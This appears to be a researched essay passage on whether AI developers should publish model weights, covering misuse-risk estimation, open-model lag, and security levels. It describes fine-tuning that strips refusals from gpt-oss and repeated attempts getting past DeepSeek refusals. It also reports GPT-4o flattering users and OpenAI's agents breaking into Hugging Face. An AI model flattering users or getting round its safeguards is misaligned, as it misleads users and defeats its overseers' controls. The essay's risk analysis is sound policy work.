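Permanent access is also worth less to people who cannot afford the computers needed to run the model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). At two bytes each, they would fill almost 6 terabytes, about 40 times as much as the 70-billion-weight model in the previous section.

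### The arguments on each side

The case for publishing has three premises:

- Some research requires full control of a model.
- Whoever runs controlled access can refuse or withdraw it.
- Publishing adds little risk, because similar models are already public.

The case against has four:

- Nobody can undo a release.
- Users can remove the safeguards.
- Some capabilities are dangerous in the wrong hands.
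- Controlled access gives researchers most of the insight anyway.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) made an early case against publishing weights, arguing that some highly capable models might soon be too dangerous to open-source. It also argued that developers could pursue many of the aims of open-sourcing in other ways, such as gradual release and structured access for researchers.

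*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes benefits for innovation, competition, transparency and the distribution of power. It finds existing research insufficient to establish how much misuse risk open models add beyond that of older technology. In July 2024, NTIA advised the US government to watch for risks but not to restrict the weights of the models then available. NTIA acknowledged that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future models (Nextgov, *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024). That limitation matters more now because the open models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones NTIA considered.

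### Research that needs the whole model

Much of the research described in earlier sections depended on weights that anyone could download. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, planted hidden behaviours in Meta's Llama. It is hard to imagine a developer letting strangers do the same to a closed model on its own servers. Casper and colleagues write that DeepSeek's release of R1 made independent safety research possible on a model nearly as capable as the best of the time.

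These researchers needed a model they could alter or inspect, but it rarely had to be the newest. Some used GPT-2, which dates from 2019. This need is therefore a strong reason to open some good models, but a much weaker reason to open the most capable one. It is a stronger reason when a behaviour appears only in large models, or when the question is about one particular model. Studying Llama, for example, would not explain why a particular loan model penalises young applicants.

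### Access that someone else controls

Developers have suspended researchers' accounts and retired the versions they were studying. In July 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Once researchers have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can withdraw their copy in these ways.

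A legal right to access, or a safe harbour with an independent referee, would address much of this worry without requiring publication. No leading developer offers outsiders such a guarantee, so the argument's premise holds for now. But the argument supports guaranteed access, and publication is only one way to provide it.

### How much risk a release adds

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' framework for assessing misuse. An assessor specifies the threat, then works out the risk and the defences that exist without open models. She then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how hard it would be to defend against, and states her assumptions and uncertainty.

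Some invented numbers show why the comparison matters. Suppose that criminals attempt 1,000 break-ins a month and succeed in 20 with the models already public. If a new release raised this to 22, then:

added harm = harm with the release − harm without it = 22 − 20 = 2

If a new model raises the number of successful break-ins from 20 to 22, only the additional 2 should be attributed to it. But this method misses cumulative increases, because 22 then becomes the baseline for the next developer. Ten releases could each add 2 and together double the original number, while every developer correctly reported that its own contribution was small. Somebody other than the developers therefore has to track the total.

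OpenAI made the most careful public attempt at such a comparison before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that most developers test the model as released, although attackers can modify it before using it. They considered an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. To simulate that attacker, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

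Refusals fell to nearly zero in the altered model, with little loss of general ability. On OpenAI's internal tests, it scored lower overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. On outside biology tests, it scored about the same as o3. It was at most slightly better at biology than open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that the altered model had not reached "High" in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

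The study is a good template, though a company was judging its own release. One shortcut counted against gpt-oss, because the researchers did not give the rival open models the same hostile training and so probably overestimated what gpt-oss added. A more lasting problem is that they measured what the best methods of 2025 could get out of the model, while attackers can apply the methods of 2027 to the same weights.

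### How far open models trail

The added-risk premise depends on the gap between the model in question and the best one already public. Researchers usually measure this gap in time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a general index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the first publicly available closed model to reach that score, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

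Other estimates are mostly longer. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in October for hacking ability alone. The leading open model on Epoch's measure was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that some developers train on the public questions or very similar material, so the shortest estimates may understate the lag.

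If the open models would have caught up anyway, a release only brings the harm forward:

added harm ≈ months brought forward × extra harm per month

For a model weaker than those already public, the lag is zero months. Suppose instead that Anthropic published its best model, and that criminals used it for 50 extra successful attacks a month. The release would add about 150 attacks if the lag were three months and about 300 if it were six.

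This assumes that other developers keep publishing at the same pace whatever Anthropic does. If they all withheld the weights of models above some level of capability, the first to publish could bring the harm forward by years. One company can reasonably forecast that someone else will release a similar model soon, but that forecast is a poor argument for publishing if every company relies on it.

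Defenders can also use the interval. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described it as preparation time, when people with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. In a later test, the lag had broadly held while abilities had risen. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

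### Whether the danger has arrived

Most people agree that some capabilities are dangerous, but they disagree about whether public models have them yet. The clearest recent evidence comes from software updates. Programmers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive it, and an attacker who reads the fix can work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

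Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, gives the best reply but also doubts it. Lambert, who has defended open models, had written that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Claude Mythos, a closed model known for its hacking ability, had become public in April. GLM-5.3 had since reached that level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of disaster. A wave of serious software flaws followed in October. Lambert largely stands by the argument but is "nervous" about it, and no longer thinks "fine" is the right word. An attack also takes more than a working exploit, since in the Firefox case the attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

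A quiet month is weak evidence of safety, since victims may not discover a break-in right away. The October flaws are also weak evidence that open weights are dangerous, because closed models can find flaws too. Defenders also use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used the older GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, concludes that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

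Papadatos has the stronger argument where the victims are slow to update. Hugging Face had skilled staff who could use a model during an attack, and most hospitals do not. So for hacking, a developer can no longer assume the added-risk premise and has to show that it holds for the particular model.

### Irreversible release and removable safeguards

When GPT-4o began flattering its users in 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version within days. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published the same year, because it cannot recall downloaded copies. The model had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone, according to Casper and colleagues. An irreversible release is not necessarily harmful, but a mistaken estimate of its harm is much more serious.

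Safeguards such as filters and monitoring sit outside the model, so someone who runs their own copy can leave them out. Refusals are trained into the model, but the gpt-oss study shows that further training can remove them. Often further training isn't even necessary. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

The developer of a closed model can notice when someone gets around its safeguards, block the method and ban the account. The usual objection, that people get around the safeguards of closed models too, therefore doesn't refute the premise about safeguards, at least for safeguards that work by making a model refuse to help.

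### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can instead remove hazardous documents from the training data to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, not just get past its refusals. Kyle O'Brien and others tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens, meant to restore the missing biological knowledge. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker with good documents or a search tool can get around part of the protection.

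Casper and colleagues review this and similar research. Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science or engineering. It does little to prevent general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can learn from almost any source. The filter in O'Brien's study took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it discarded many harmless documents.

Removing only some of the training data on a subject may not reduce what a model knows about it. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, which had no such cut. The two models did about equally well on both general and biology tests. One plausible explanation is that most facts appear many times in training data, so half the documents still contain nearly all of them.

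Hacking is a harder subject to filter, because the same knowledge helps people write and defend software. Moonshot tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026, removing material related to cyberattacks from training before it published the weights. Constantin gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
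| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The new model would have gained 57.2 points on its predecessor, but the cuts removed 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. Most of the improvement probably came from getting better at programming in general, which no filter for attack material would prevent. AISI's tests also suggest this, since the released model still matched Claude Mythos 5.

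Moonshot's experiment is still valuable because the company also trained a version without the cuts and published both scores, so outsiders can see how much the cuts changed the result. The released model also scored below a rival that was already open, which supports a claim that releasing it added little risk, as measured by this one test. Outsiders would learn more from a third score, for the released model after an attacker had trained it on the material that was cut.

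### What keeping the weights secret requires

Withholding weights protects the public only if nobody steals them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and others at RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. The attacker budgets they give are rough illustrations for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Budget |
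|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | $1 billion |

The lower levels mostly require ordinary good security practice. To go higher, a company has to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, cut the number of staff who can reach them, limit how fast data can leave, and guard against its own employees. RAND judged that no company could reach SL5 without help from national security agencies.

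Developers' own statements are hard to place on this scale. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said they should stop most criminal groups, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes aimed specifically at the company. That is roughly SL3 without the protection against insiders that SL3 includes. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND levels as targets for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. Neither company claims in these statements that it could keep out a determined state.

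Keeping weights secret is useful even if rival states will steal the best models, though some defenders of open weights argue otherwise. A thief has good reason to keep stolen weights private, while a public release also gives them to the amateurs and criminals that SL3 security would have stopped. Weak security does reduce the benefit of withholding weights, and a company that keeps a model closed because it is dangerous should be able to say which attackers it can keep out.

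### Whether controlled access is enough

Remote execution can work nearly as well as a download when a researcher can state the question in advance. The loan researcher's narrower request would have let her test her age feature without receiving any weights.

It works less well for exploration, and rival teams need to be able to repeat the work without asking the same company. Embedded evaluators can explore more freely, but there are still few. Seger and colleagues' alternatives are technically sound, but most researchers still cannot use them. A developer that cites controlled access as its reason for withholding a model should be providing some.

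### An order for deciding

In the United States, developers largely decide for themselves whether to publish a model's weights. On 5 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary review of advanced AI. A week later, the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful open models (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, 2026). According to Mozilla's September edition, Washington had debated banning open weights and decided against it.

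A developer could take the decision in this order:

1. Name the questions that the weights would help outsiders answer. If the answers lie in the training data or the system prompt, publish those first.
2. Measure the model at its worst, after hostile training with the money and skill a serious attacker would have. Check as well whether it reproduces personal data.
3. Compare it with the best open models after the same treatment. If it adds nothing dangerous, go to step 7.
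4. If it does, remove the dangerous material, retrain and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. If it is still ahead, estimate how many months a release would bring the danger forward and what defenders could do in that time.
6. Unless the benefits clearly outweigh that harm, keep the weights closed, secure them against the attackers who matter, offer controlled access, and set a date to return to step 3.
7. Before publishing, let outsiders test a hosted version. Then release the weights with a fixed version number, the default system prompt and as much of the training data as the law allows.

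Moonshot already does part of step 7. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that British and American government testers examined the model's hacking ability between those dates. They found it well behind the leading American models, but its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder. Eleven days is long enough for an initial assessment but probably too short to act on a bad result.

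Suppose the loan model is modest, with 8 billion weights and no special ability in science or hacking. Outsiders need its activations to explain the age gap, so publishing the weights would help them. Even if someone retrained it to cause harm, it would almost certainly be far weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which any criminal can already download. Privacy is a more likely obstacle. If the developer trained the model on real borrowers' files, it might repeat their details, and nobody could take those back either. The developer should test for this, retrain the model without the files if necessary, and then publish the weights.

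Suppose a closed model can complete a long simulated attack that no open model can. Researchers would learn a great deal from its weights, but step 3 shows a real difference between it and the open models. If filtering removed only a sixth of its improvement, as in Moonshot's case, it would probably still be ahead. On current estimates for hacking, a release would make its abilities publicly available 4 to 7 months early, while hospitals and software companies were still repairing the flaws it can find. The developer should keep the weights closed for now, run outside researchers' experiments on them, and repeat the comparison in six months. By then an open model may have caught up, and publishing the weights could add very little risk.
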